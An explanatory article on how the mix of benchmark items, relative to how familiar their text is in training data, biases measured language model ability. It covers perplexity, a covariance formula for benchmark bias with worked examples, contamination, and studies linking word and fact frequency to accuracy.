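# How the choice of benchmark items relative to training data biases measured language model ability

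## Text probability and what a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to test an artificial intelligence system. A benchmark for language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, might contain thirty competition mathematics problems, 164 programming exercises or several thousand questions about passages of text. Each question or task, together with the rule for marking it, is called an item. Researchers run the model on every item, mark the answers and report the average score, usually as a percentage.

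People usually take a benchmark score as evidence of how well a model will do on other work, such as answering questions from a hospital's staff, or mathematics in general. That inference is safe only if the benchmark items resemble the other work in whatever respects affect the model's success. One such respect is how common the material is in the model's training text. Language models tend to do better with familiar wording, answers and kinds of task, so a benchmark that consists mostly of familiar items can overstate how well a model will do on less familiar work. The size and direction of the error can be worked out with fairly simple arithmetic, given a measure of how common a piece of text is and an exact definition of a score.

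### Predicting the next word

Developers train a language model mainly to predict the next word of a text. After the input "I wrote a", for example, a model should assign a high probability to "letter" or "book" and a low one to "waffle" or "the" (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *Embers of autoregression*). The model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to calculate a probability for each word in its vocabulary. The parameters start out random. Training software takes passages of text, mostly from the Internet, compares the model's prediction at each position with the word that came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that word more probable after the same input. To produce text, software draws a word according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the input and repeats the process.

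A model learns much more than grammar by predicting text. Predicting what follows "17 + 34 =" takes arithmetic, and predicting what follows "In summary" takes some ability to summarise. But the model gets very uneven practice, because some sums, phrasings and puzzles appear on the Internet many times and others hardly at all.

A model trained only to predict the next word is limited in what it can do, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Post-training*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing. Developers therefore add further training stages. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, in the RLHF Book, lists the usual ones as instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good responses. Preference tuning steers it towards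 answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, the model attempts problems in fields such as mathematics, software marks the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, owe much of their ability to this last stage.

These stages make it harder to say what is familiar to a model. A type of problem that is rare on the Internet may be common among the reinforcement learning tasks, and outsiders seldom know which tasks a developer used. McCoy and colleagues set instruction tuning aside because they conjectured that next-word prediction, as a much longer phase, shapes a model more. Their main experiments covered GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models that had not gone through long reinforcement learning on reasoning, so the conjecture needs new tests on models that have.

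### The probability of a sentence

A model that assigns a probability to every possible next word also assigns one to every whole text. By the chain rule of probability, a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it.

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, work this out for a short sentence, "I want English food", with counts from the Berkeley Restaurant Project, a dialogue system that answered questions about restaurants in Berkeley, California. Their simple model predicts each word from only the word before it, using probabilities calculated from 9,332 sentences that users put to the system. The word "I" occurs 2,533 times in those sentences and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "I" is 827/2,533, or 0.33. Jurafsky and Martin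 leave "I want Chinese food" as an exercise for the reader. The two sentences compare word by word as follows, with surprisal (explained below) in bits.

| Prediction | "English": probability | "English": surprisal | "Chinese": probability | "Chinese": surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" at the start | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| "want" after "I" | 0.33 | 1.6 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| the cuisine after "want" | 0.0011 | 9.8 | 0.0065 | 7.3 |
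| "food" after the cuisine | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| end of sentence after "food" | 0.68 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.6 |
| Whole sentence | 0.000031 | 15.0 | 0.00019 | 12.4 |

Products of many small numbers soon become too small for a computer to store, so software adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The base-2 log probability of "I want English food" is −15.0. Surprisal is the negative of the log probability, so the sentence has a surprisal of 15.0 bits. The surprisal of a single word is −log₂ of its probability given the words before it. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of one bit, the same as the result of a fair coin toss. The word "English" contributes about two thirds of the sentence's 15.0 bits.

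Long texts have lower probabilities than short ones simply because there are more factors to multiply. To compare texts of different lengths, researchers use perplexity, which is a figure per word:

perplexity = P(w₁, …, wₙ)^(−1/n) = 2^(total surprisal ÷ n)

The model makes five predictions for "I want English food", counting the end of the sentence, so the sentence's 15.0 bits average 3.0 bits per prediction. The perplexity is therefore about 2³, or 8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words at each step. For "I want Chinese food" the perplexity is about 5.6.

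A text has a probability only according to a particular model or body of text, so a researcher who calls a benchmark item improbable has to say which one. In questions people asked about restaurants in Berkeley, "Chinese food" is about six times as probable as "English food". Jurafsky and Martin suggest that the difference may be more cultural than linguistic, since the people asking wanted Chinese food more often. Probability also varies between models trained on the same newspaper. On a test set of 1.5 million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, the perplexity was 962 for a model that ignored the preceding words, 170 for one that used one preceding word and 109 for one that used two.

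Modern models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a model might split "probability" into "prob" and "ability". *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) shows that multiplying the token probabilities gives the wrong probability for a word in models whose tokens mark where a word begins, such as the GPT family. Many linguistic studies had left out the necessary correction. When Pimentel and Meister redid two earlier analyses with it, the measured quantities changed by a statistically significant amount, but the conclusions did not change. An error of that size would probably not move many items from the common group to the rare one. Comparing perplexities across models is riskier, because the figures are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary.

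A benchmark item can be rare in three ways. Suppose the model has to decode a message written in a simple cipher. The input probability is the text probability of the coded message. The output probability is the text probability of the correct answer, the decoded sentence, considered apart from the question. The task frequency is how often people discuss or use the cipher. An ordinary sentence can be written in an obscure cipher, so a single number can't describe how rare the item is. McCoy and colleagues found that accuracy tended to fall as each of the three fell, though input probability mattered less than output probability.

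### Training, item and target distributions

A distribution describes how often each kind of thing occurs, and a benchmark score involves three of them. The training distribution describes the training data and shapes what the model is good at. The item distribution is how often each kind of item appears in the benchmark, and the benchmark's designers choose it. The target distribution is how often each kind of item appears in the situations the score is meant to describe. Anyone who uses the score to support a claim chooses the target distribution, often without noticing.

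The target text is easy to specify for a narrow product. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a system that translates hotel booking requests needs a test set of hotel booking requests. For a general-purpose model, they advise drawing on a wide variety of texts, which is sound but does not specify the proportions.

According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), benchmark designers pick items that cover a range of difficulty, are clearly answerable and have answers that someone can verify. The items are therefore not a random sample of all the questions designers might ask. These requirements are sensible, but they may bias a benchmark towards familiar material, because a question with an agreed answer is often one that many people have already written about.

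Contamination and familiarity are easy to confuse. A benchmark item is contaminated if the training data contains the item or its answer, and familiar if the training data contains plenty of similar text, whether or not it contains the item. A newly written quadratic equation with coefficients nobody has used before is uncontaminated but about as familiar as an item can be. A puzzle that resembles almost nothing else in the training data can still be contaminated if the data includes a forum post with the puzzle and its answer.

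Developers can look for contaminated items and delete them from the training data, but they cannot remove familiarity this way, because making the quadratic equation unfamiliar would require deleting most of school algebra.

In practice the line between the two is blurred. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing exact copies does not end contamination, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions of the question can remain and still point to the right answer. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues tested this in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They searched the whole post-training dataset of an open model, Olmo 3, for "semantic duplicates", meaning training items with the same content as a benchmark item in quite different words. They then further trained Olmo 3 and Qwen models on such duplicates,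 some natural and some synthetic. Scores could rise even on items from the same benchmark whose duplicates had been left out of this training. At realistic rates of contamination, scores on these items rose about as much as they did after training on exact copies, or more. Scores on related benchmarks did not rise.

Spiesberger and colleagues also trained models on items that were similar to the benchmark's but not duplicates of them, and found no such gain. That result counts against using the word "familiarity" loosely, because a modest amount of extra text on the same topic did not by itself raise scores. It does not show the effect of the much larger differences in frequency across a model's whole training data, because brief further training adds very little to what the model has already processed.

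### The score as a weighted average

Let x stand for a kind of item. Write a(x) for the model's accuracy on items of that kind, which is the probability that it answers such an item correctly. Write b(x) for the share of the benchmark that such items make up and u(x) for their share of the target. Then

benchmark score = Σ b(x) a(x)

target score = Σ u(x) a(x)

where Σ means a sum over all kinds of item. The accuracies are the same in both lines and only the weights differ. The bias of the benchmark is the first sum minus the second:

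bias = Σ b(x) a(x) − Σ u(x) a(x)

A small rearrangement makes this more informative. Let r(x) = b(x) / u(x), the factor by which the benchmark over-represents items of kind x. A ratio of 2 means that they are twice as common in the benchmark as in the target. Because b(x) equals u(x) r(x), the benchmark score is the average of r × a under the target distribution. Writing E for an average under the target distribution,

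bias = E[r a] − E[a]

The average of r itself is Σ u(x) × b(x) / u(x), which is Σ b(x), which is 1, since the shares of a benchmark add up to one. Multiplying the last term by E[r] therefore changes nothing:

bias = E[r a] − E[r] E[a] = Cov(r, a)

The right-hand side is the definition of a covariance, a number that is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. The score is therefore too high when the benchmark over-represents items the model does better on, and too low when it over-represents items the model does worse on. The derivation requires every kind of item in the benchmark to also occur in the target, because otherwise the ratio would divide by zero.

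"Easier" in that statement means easier for the model in question, and people are poor judges of that. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, estimates how hard each question in GPQA-Diamond was for 22 leading models. GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels.

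The formula also doesn't distinguish between causes. Rare items may be harder because they are rare, or because they tend to be longer or more intricate. The bias in the score is the same in both cases, but the right remedy may differ.

Survey statisticians know this result well. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives the equivalent for opinion polls, where the gap between the sample's average and the population's average is also a covariance, between a person's answer and whether that person ended up in the sample. Meng then splits the error into factors. The same step for a benchmark gives

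bias = ρ × σᵣ × σₐ

where ρ is the correlation between over-representation and accuracy, σᵣ is the spread of the ratio r, and σₐ is the spread of the model's accuracy across kinds of item, all of them calculated under the target distribution. The bias disappears if any one factor is zero. A benchmark with exactly the target's mix has no spread in r. A model that does equally well on everything has no spread in accuracy, and for such a model the choice of items makes no difference to the average. It follows that the same benchmark can be badly biased for one model and nearly harmless for another.

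### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 95 percent of common items correctly, 75 percent of uncommon ones and 40 percent of rare ones. The benchmark is 80 percent common items, 15 percent uncommon and 5 percent rare. One person wants to use the score for a broad claim about the skill, covering both ordinary and odd cases, and their target mix is 40, 35 and 25 percent. Another runs a service whose users mostly ask ordinary things, and their target mix is 90, 8 and 2 percent.

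| Kind of item | Accuracy | Benchmark share | Broad target share | Ratio r | Everyday target share | Ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 95% | 80% | 40% | 2.00 | 90% | 0.89 |
| Uncommon | 75% | 15% | 35% | 0.43 | 8% | 1.88 |
| Rare | 40% | 5% | 25% | 0.20 | 2% | 2.50 |
| Average accuracy | | 89.25% | 74.25% | | 92.3% | |

The benchmark overstates the model's accuracy on the broad target by 15 percentage points. In the covariance, each kind of item contributes its target share, times the amount by which its ratio exceeds 1, times the amount by which its accuracy exceeds the target average of 74.25. Common items contribute 0.40 × 1.00 × 20.75, or 8.3 points, and rare items contribute 0.25 × (−0.80) × (−34.25), or 6.85 points. The surplus of easy, common items therefore matters about as much as the shortage of hard, rare ones. Uncommon items subtract 0.15 points.

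The same benchmark understates the model's accuracy by about 3 points when measured against the everyday target. Rare items make up 5% of the benchmark, which is too few for the broad claim but more than double the right share for the everyday one. Whether a benchmark is biased therefore depends on which claim its score is supposed to support.

This bias can distort rankings more than single scores. Suppose a second model gets 91 percent of common items, 85 percent of uncommon ones and 70 percent of rare ones. It scores 89.05 on the benchmark, slightly below the first model's 89.25. On the broad target it scores 83.65, more than nine points above the first model. The benchmark ranks the first model higher because it gives four fifths of its weight to common items, the only kind on which that model is better.

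Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) study this kind of reversal in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, with difficulty in place of x. They prove that if the gap between two models changes only gradually as items get harder, the benchmark can distort that gap by at most the rate of change multiplied by the distance between the benchmark's spread of difficulty and the target's. This distance is the average amount items would have to move along a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 to turn one spread into the other. They estimated item difficulty for 25 well-known benchmarks from the records of many models and found that 10 were at least 0.1 away from an even spread, including MATH-500, a widely used mathematics benchmark, at 0.164 and ScienceQA at 0.178.

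Those figures concern difficulty, not text probability, so they are not evidence that benchmarks favour familiar text. They do show that a benchmark's mix of items can differ greatly from a neutral reference even if nobody meant to favour one region. Sun and colleagues use the even spread as their reference because, as they prove, it is the only choice that protects against the worst case when nobody knows where on the scale two models differ. They accept an uneven spread if it matches the purpose of the evaluation. Text probability has no similar default, because weighting every possible string of words equally would give a set made up almost entirely of gibberish. Anyone who worries about rare inputs therefore has to decide which ones count, and how much.

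### Why more items do not remove the bias

A larger benchmark gives a more precise score, which is easily mistaken for a more accurate one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the standard treatment, which assumes that the items are a random draw from an unseen, infinite population of questions. The benchmark score then estimates the average score over that population. For items marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of items. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the score.

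If the observed score on the imaginary benchmark stays at its expected value of 89.25, 100 items give an interval of roughly 83 to 95. (The formula is unreliable at that size; *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it below a few hundred items.) With 1,000 items the interval is 87.3 to 91.2, and with 10,000 it is 88.6 to 89.9. The accuracy on the broad target, 74.25, lies outside all three intervals. Adding items from the same source narrows the interval around 89.25 because they are drawn from a population with the benchmark's own 80/15/5 mix.

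A random sample of just nine items from the broad target would have a standard error of about 14.6 points, slightly less than the 15 points by which the benchmark misses however many items it has. Meng found the same effect in surveys before the 2016 US presidential election. Some 2.3 million responses, from about one percent of eligible voters, estimated Donald Trump's support no better than a simple random sample of about 400 people would have. This resulted from a correlation of only about −0.005 between responding to the surveys and supporting Trump. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the general pattern in which more data make people surer of a wrong answer.

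Extra items sometimes add less precision than they seem to. Many benchmarks include several questions about one passage, or one question translated into several languages, and answers within such a cluster tend to be right or wrong together. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for the clusters, the standard error was about three times as large as the simple formula gives. Miller also recommends running a model several times on each question, which removes some of the noise in its answers, but none of these corrections changes the mix of items.

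NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider set of similar questions. The error bar for generalized accuracy is wider because it includes the uncertainty from which questions the designers picked, and some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy still covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, so it also leaves out any rare items in the target that are unlike them.

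Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, measured a bias of this sort in real benchmarks. They compared seven small open models' scores on the original wording of eight tasks with their average scores over many natural rewordings of the same items. In 38 of the 56 comparisons, the original wording gave a systematically different result, by up to 15 percentage points, and the error went in both directions with no clear pattern. They attribute this to the related ways in which a benchmark's questions are phrased, which mean that a thousand items are not a thousand independent samples of how people ask things. They also prove that scores from such a benchmark cannot separate a model's ability from the effect of the phrasing, because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount would produce identical results.

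Adding items helps if researchers break the score down, because it makes the estimate of accuracy on rare items more precise. With 100 items in the imaginary benchmark, only five are rare, and an accuracy of 40 percent on those five has a standard error of 22 points. With 10,000 items, 500 are rare and the standard error falls to about 2 points. Researchers could then report the three accuracies separately and reweight them to suit the claim at issue. They could not do this from the overall score of 89.25 percent alone, however many items it was based on.

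## How closely benchmark wording follows training data

To estimate the bias of a real benchmark, researchers need to tell familiar items from unfamiliar ones. Ideally they would look up each item in the model's training data, but most developers keep that data secret. Researchers therefore either study the few models whose training data is public or estimate familiarity by other means.

### Ways to measure familiarity

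The most direct method is to count how often the words, numbers or names in an item appear in a training corpus, the text used to train a model. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, indexes the complete training corpus of two OLMo models, including the text from the later stages of pretraining, and counts the mentions of each named entity under any of its names.

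Counts of single words are a poor guide to whether a corpus contains a particular fact. Many documents may mention Dante and many may mention Florence, while far fewer mention both. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, therefore counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. This count is still approximate. When they read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33 percent of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained some relevant information.

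If the training data is secret, researchers can use an open model as a stand-in and calculate the log probability it assigns to the text. McCoy and colleagues used GPT-2 this way. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) defines a rare statement as one to which a pretrained model assigns a lower probability than to other statements of similar length and format. GPT-4 was 21 percent worse at identifying incorrect statements in the rare set than in the common set. A stand-in can assign a high probability to ordinary phrasing that appears nowhere word for word, even though an exact count would be zero. But it has its own training data, and it may assign a low probability to a statement because it is clumsy or false, not because the subject is rare.

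Researchers can also count web search results, or public code repositories that use a particular programming language. These counts take little effort and cover material that open corpora lack. However, they reflect what is online at the time of the search, which can differ from the training data because developers filter the text they collect, remove duplicates and repeat the sources they value. No public count includes the private tasks that developers use for reinforcement learning.

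Even when a model's training data is secret, an open corpus is a reasonable guide to which facts are rare in that data if it consists of public text. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, in five separately collected corpora. The rank correlations between corpora were 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that two corpora put the questions in exactly the same order. An open corpus is a weaker guide for a model trained heavily on licensed or synthetic data. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which compares 32 models using counts from one public corpus, therefore treats its findings about exposure as associations, not as measurements of any model's training data.

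### Arithmetic and trivia

Early evidence that these counts predict accuracy came from arithmetic tests. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested three open models trained on the Pile, a public corpus of about 800 gigabytes. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile, then asked the models to add or multiply pairs of numbers, one below 100 and the other up to 50. They defined the performance gap as the accuracy on the most frequent tenth of numbers minus the accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

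With two worked examples in the prompt, the largest model, GPT-J-6B, answered 35.9 percent of multiplication questions correctly, with a performance gap of 77.6 percentage points. For addition, accuracy was 88.2 percent and the gap was 16.8 points. Multiplication accuracy differed by more than 20 points between questions about 24 and questions about 23. Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile, so the effect does not depend on a number being nearly absent from it.

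On one task, converting decades to years, GPT-J was almost perfect after eight examples, and its accuracy no longer depended on frequency. This conversion only requires adding a zero, so the model had probably learned a rule that works for any number.

Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Small and round numbers are common in text and also easier to multiply, so some of the gap may come from difficulty.

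Newer models have largely surpassed these accuracy figures. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports excellent addition from models with and without extended reasoning. Multiplication remained poor in the models without it, while reasoning models did better by writing between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. The comparison did not use frequency counts, so it does not show whether the remaining errors fall on rarer numbers. Wording still made a large difference for Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), it solved about 97 percent of sums written in digits and between 17 and 38 percent in the verbal formats. Sums in words are presumably rarer than sums in digits, but this comparison did not measure frequency either.

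The evidence on factual questions is stronger because Kandpal and colleagues changed the training data. They first found that the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, on TriviaQA rose from 25 percent for questions with about 10 relevant training documents to over 55 percent for questions with about 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the C4 corpus. They chose 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30 percent of C4, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and changed little on those that had few. The questions were the same in both runs, so their difficulty cannot explain the fall.

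On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, human annotators were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The annotators had the supporting Wikipedia text in front of them, so this result rules out rare questions being harder to understand, but it does not measure how hard the facts are to remember. Models given the right paragraph showed the same pattern. A model that can search for documents should therefore lose less accuracy on rare facts if the search finds the right documents.

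By the same counts, TriviaQA questions often concern facts that appear in between 100 and 100,000 documents, so a TriviaQA score mostly measures knowledge of fairly well-documented facts. Kandpal and colleagues also discarded questions for which they found no relevant documents, because they attributed most of these to errors in matching names. This was a sensible precaution, but it excluded the very rarest facts.

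Work on later open models agrees with these results. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) follows an OLMo model through training and finds a roughly linear relation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance that the model recalls it. The relation appears early in training, strengthens later and holds across languages. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) tests whether models can expand the abbreviations that doctors use. Accuracy correlated with the estimated number of times each abbreviation appeared alongside its meaning in the training data, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.72 depending on the model, although larger models gradually learned rarer terms. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that larger models do better on average but still fail persistently on rare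 knowledge.

### Word frequencies in whole benchmarks

Counts for single facts do not show whether the wording of a whole benchmark affects its scores. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared benchmarks with training corpora using a measure called unigram cross-entropy:

H(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

The sum runs over every distinct word w in the benchmark. Q(w) is the word's share of all the words in the benchmark, and P(w) is its share of those in the training corpus. The result is the average surprisal of the benchmark's words for a predictor that uses each word's frequency in the corpus but not its context. A lower result means the benchmark's words are more common in the corpus. A word missing from the corpus gets a count of one, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

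The measure splits into two parts:

H(Q, P) = H(Q) + D(Q‖P)

H(Q) is the entropy of the benchmark's own words, which is higher when the benchmark uses a larger vocabulary more evenly. D(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of word frequencies match and grows as they differ more. H(Q) is the same for every corpus, so for a single benchmark the differences between corpora are differences in divergence. But H(Q) varied by 1.86 bits between benchmarks, more than any benchmark's figures varied between corpora. The measure can therefore be used to find which corpus is closest to a benchmark, but not which of two benchmarks is more familiar.

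Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch on four English corpora with the same training recipe. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for educational value, DCLM and C4 consist of web pages filtered in different ways, and OpenWebText consists of pages linked from Reddit. The models had 402 million, 1.33 billion or 3.36 billion parameters, and the training subsets had 8.5, 26 or 60 billion tokens. They used OpenWebText only in the smallest runs. They tested each model without worked examples on ten benchmarks: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, OpenBookQA, MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA, SWAG, Social IQA and LAMBADA. The first five consist largely of science and exam questions, and the rest test everyday reasoning or the ability to continue a passage.

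On every benchmark, the corpus with the lower cross-entropy tended to produce the better model. The models with 1.33 billion parameters, each trained on 26 billion tokens, gave these results on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler school science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a description:

| Training corpus | ARC-Easy: cross-entropy (bits) | ARC-Easy: score | HellaSwag: cross-entropy (bits) | HellaSwag: score |
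|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 65.87% | 11.20 | 40.21% |
| DCLM | 11.55 | 63.17% | 11.06 | 40.75% |
| C4 | 11.65 | 54.55% | 11.04 | 41.29% |

The difference between 11.19 and 11.65 bits means that a typical word in ARC-Easy is about 1.4 times as common in FineWeb-Edu as in C4. The ARC-Easy scores differ by more than 11 points. The order of the corpora reverses on HellaSwag, although the scores are within about one point of each other. This reversal rules out the explanation that FineWeb-Edu is a better corpus for every purpose.

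Cross-entropy does not determine the score by itself. The figures for each corpus barely changed between subsets, since a larger sample of the same text has almost the same word frequencies, but ARC-Easy scores rose with more training and larger models:

| Parameters | Training tokens | FineWeb-Edu (11.19 bits) | C4 (11.65 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 402 million | 8.5 billion | 57.00% | 45.16% |
| 402 million | 26 billion | 62.42% | 50.38% |
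| 1.33 billion | 26 billion | 65.87% | 54.55% |
| 3.36 billion | 60 billion | 73.65% | 60.77% |

Training the smallest model on roughly three times as much text raised its score by more than 5 points on each corpus. After 26 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, it scored higher than a model eight times its size trained on 60 billion tokens of C4. The choice of corpus can therefore outweigh a large difference in model size, at least on a benchmark that suits the corpus.

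### Whether the words cause the difference

Corpora that share a benchmark's words usually share its subject matter too. A corpus that often uses the words "photosynthesis" and "friction" also contains more explanations of photosynthesis and friction, so a model trained on it may do well on ARC-Easy because it learned the science. In that case, cross-entropy would be a good indicator of useful training text, and familiar wording might contribute little to the score.

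The agreement across ten benchmarks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it looks more like three observations about broad kinds of text than ten independent ones. FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and C4 rank in only three different orders. FineWeb-Edu comes first and C4 last on all five science and exam benchmarks, C4 comes first and FineWeb-Edu last on HellaSwag and PIQA, and DCLM comes first and FineWeb-Edu last on the remaining three.

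Kim and colleagues went beyond comparing existing corpora. From DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, they selected the 20% of documents whose words best matched seven target benchmarks, and trained new models on 70 billion tokens from each selection. Average accuracy on the targets was 1.8 to 3.6 points higher than after training on random documents from the same source. Average accuracy on four other benchmarks changed by less than one point. The selection therefore improved accuracy mainly on the target benchmarks. But selecting documents by their words also changes their topics, so the experiment does not separate the effect of wording from the effect of topic.

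Two of their comparisons suggest that exact word frequencies are not the main cause. A rival method, BETR, selects documents by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text. For the smaller model trained on DCLM, BETR scored 62.96 percent on the target benchmarks and the word-based method scored 62.49, although BETR lowered cross-entropy by only 0.09 bits, compared with 0.25. BETR trailed by 0.7 to 1.5 points in the other three pairings of source and model size. In the second comparison, a filter based on three-word sequences matched the word-based filter's average accuracy to two decimal places but reduced cross-entropy only about two thirds as much. If word frequencies were the main cause of the scores, the selections that matched them less closely should have done consistently worse.

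Contamination explains little of the result. Kim and colleagues searched samples of the corpora for any 13-word sequence from a benchmark item. In nine of the twelve benchmarks they checked, fewer than 0.3 percent of items had a match. When they removed the matching documents from DCLM, repeated the selection and retrained, 3.40 points of a 4.13-point gain remained. A search for exact sequences would miss the paraphrased duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues studied, so some contamination could remain.

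The MMLU results deserve little weight. MMLU consists of four-option exam questions, so guessing gives 25 percent, and the models scored between about 23 and 26 percent. The corpora rank in the same order by MMLU score as by cross-entropy, but models at this level show almost no knowledge of the subjects, and small differences may reflect a preference for certain answer options. Kim and colleagues also applied their document filter to a much larger model, with 30 billion parameters and MMLU scores above 70 percent, but that experiment tested a way of choosing training data and did not repeat the comparison of corpora.

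The relation also fails outside the ten benchmarks. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, DCLM had the lowest cross-entropy and the worst score, 61.0 percent, while FineWeb-Edu had the highest cross-entropy and the best score, 80.9 percent. Grammar depends on word order, which a count of single words does not capture. On MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, cross-entropy was nearly the same for every corpus and the models scored close to the 20 percent expected from guessing.

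An earlier version of the paper was titled *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*. That conclusion is fair for vocabulary, since more than 99.7 percent of the words in each benchmark appear somewhere in each corpus, but common words can still set a rare task. Kim and colleagues propose paraphrasing the items to test more directly how far the relation depends on the exact words. They also leave open whether the relation holds after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, because nearly all their results concern models without either.

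The bias formula also requires the target distribution, which web counts can estimate very poorly. *Diagnosing our datasets* compares how often medical abbreviations appear in hospital discharge notes and in Dolma, a public training corpus. The rank correlation was only 0.15. "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appeared 10,766 times in the notes and 12 times alongside its meaning in Dolma. A benchmark that sampled abbreviations by their frequency in Dolma would rarely test "AVSS", even though hospital staff use it often.

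## Why accuracy falls when the task or the answer is improbable

Language models know less about facts that their training data seldom mentions. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues argue that familiarity also matters when the question fully determines the answer, because of how developers train the models. They contrast this with people, who, if they can reverse the order of ten words, can do it whether or not the result makes sense.

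"Embers of Autoregression" uses the problem that shaped a system to predict where the system will struggle with other problems. Biologists reason this way about animals. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year, do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried food. The problem that shaped language models was predicting the next word of Internet text, which is called autoregression. The "embers" are the traces of that training that remain when people use a model for something else.

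### How a likely wrong answer can beat an unlikely right one

Suppose a model has to decode a message, and consider every sentence it might give as the answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate given the message is proportional to the product of two terms:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term on the right, the likelihood, measures how well the candidate fits the message. The second, the prior, is the candidate's output probability. The full rule also divides by P(input), which is the same for every candidate and so does not affect their ranking.

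A coded message has only one correct decoding. In principle the likelihood is therefore zero for every other sentence, and the prior makes no difference. But a model learns the cipher from a limited number of examples, so its estimates of the likelihood are unlikely to be perfect. Some wrong sentences keep a small likelihood, and the prior can then tip the balance towards one of them. Here is an invented case in which the correct decoding is an odd sentence and its rival is an ordinary one:

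| Candidate | Fit (likelihood) | Prior | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decoding | 0.9 | 10⁻¹² | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Wrong but ordinary sentence | 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ |

Given the message, the wrong sentence is about 11 times as probable as the correct one, although it fits ninety times worse. If these were the only two candidates, the model would give the correct one a probability of about 8 percent. The correct sentence has about 10 bits more surprisal as text, and its better fit offsets only 6.5 of those bits.

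If the correct decoding had been as probable a sentence as the wrong one, with a prior of 10⁻⁹, it would have won by 90 to 1, even though the model's ability to decode the cipher is the same in both cases. For the improbable correct decoding to win, the likelihood of the wrong one would have to fall below 0.0009. A model can therefore avoid the error without being perfect, and the effect of output probability should shrink as the model gets better at the task.

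McCoy and colleagues use the terms "likelihood" and "prior" to describe the problem a model has to solve. They do not claim that the model calculates either one, only that its errors will look like those of a system that splits the problem this way. They also acknowledge that training other than next-word prediction could produce such errors. Any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour probable text, and any system that learns from statistics would probably do better on common tasks. Experiments that confirm the predictions therefore do not show that next-word prediction in particular is responsible.

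### Output probability, input probability and task frequency

Task frequency affects the likelihood. If a cipher is rare in the training data, the model has had little practice with it, so its estimates of how well each candidate answer fits are noisier and more wrong answers keep a substantial likelihood. In the extreme case, every candidate has about the same likelihood and the prior alone determines the answer.

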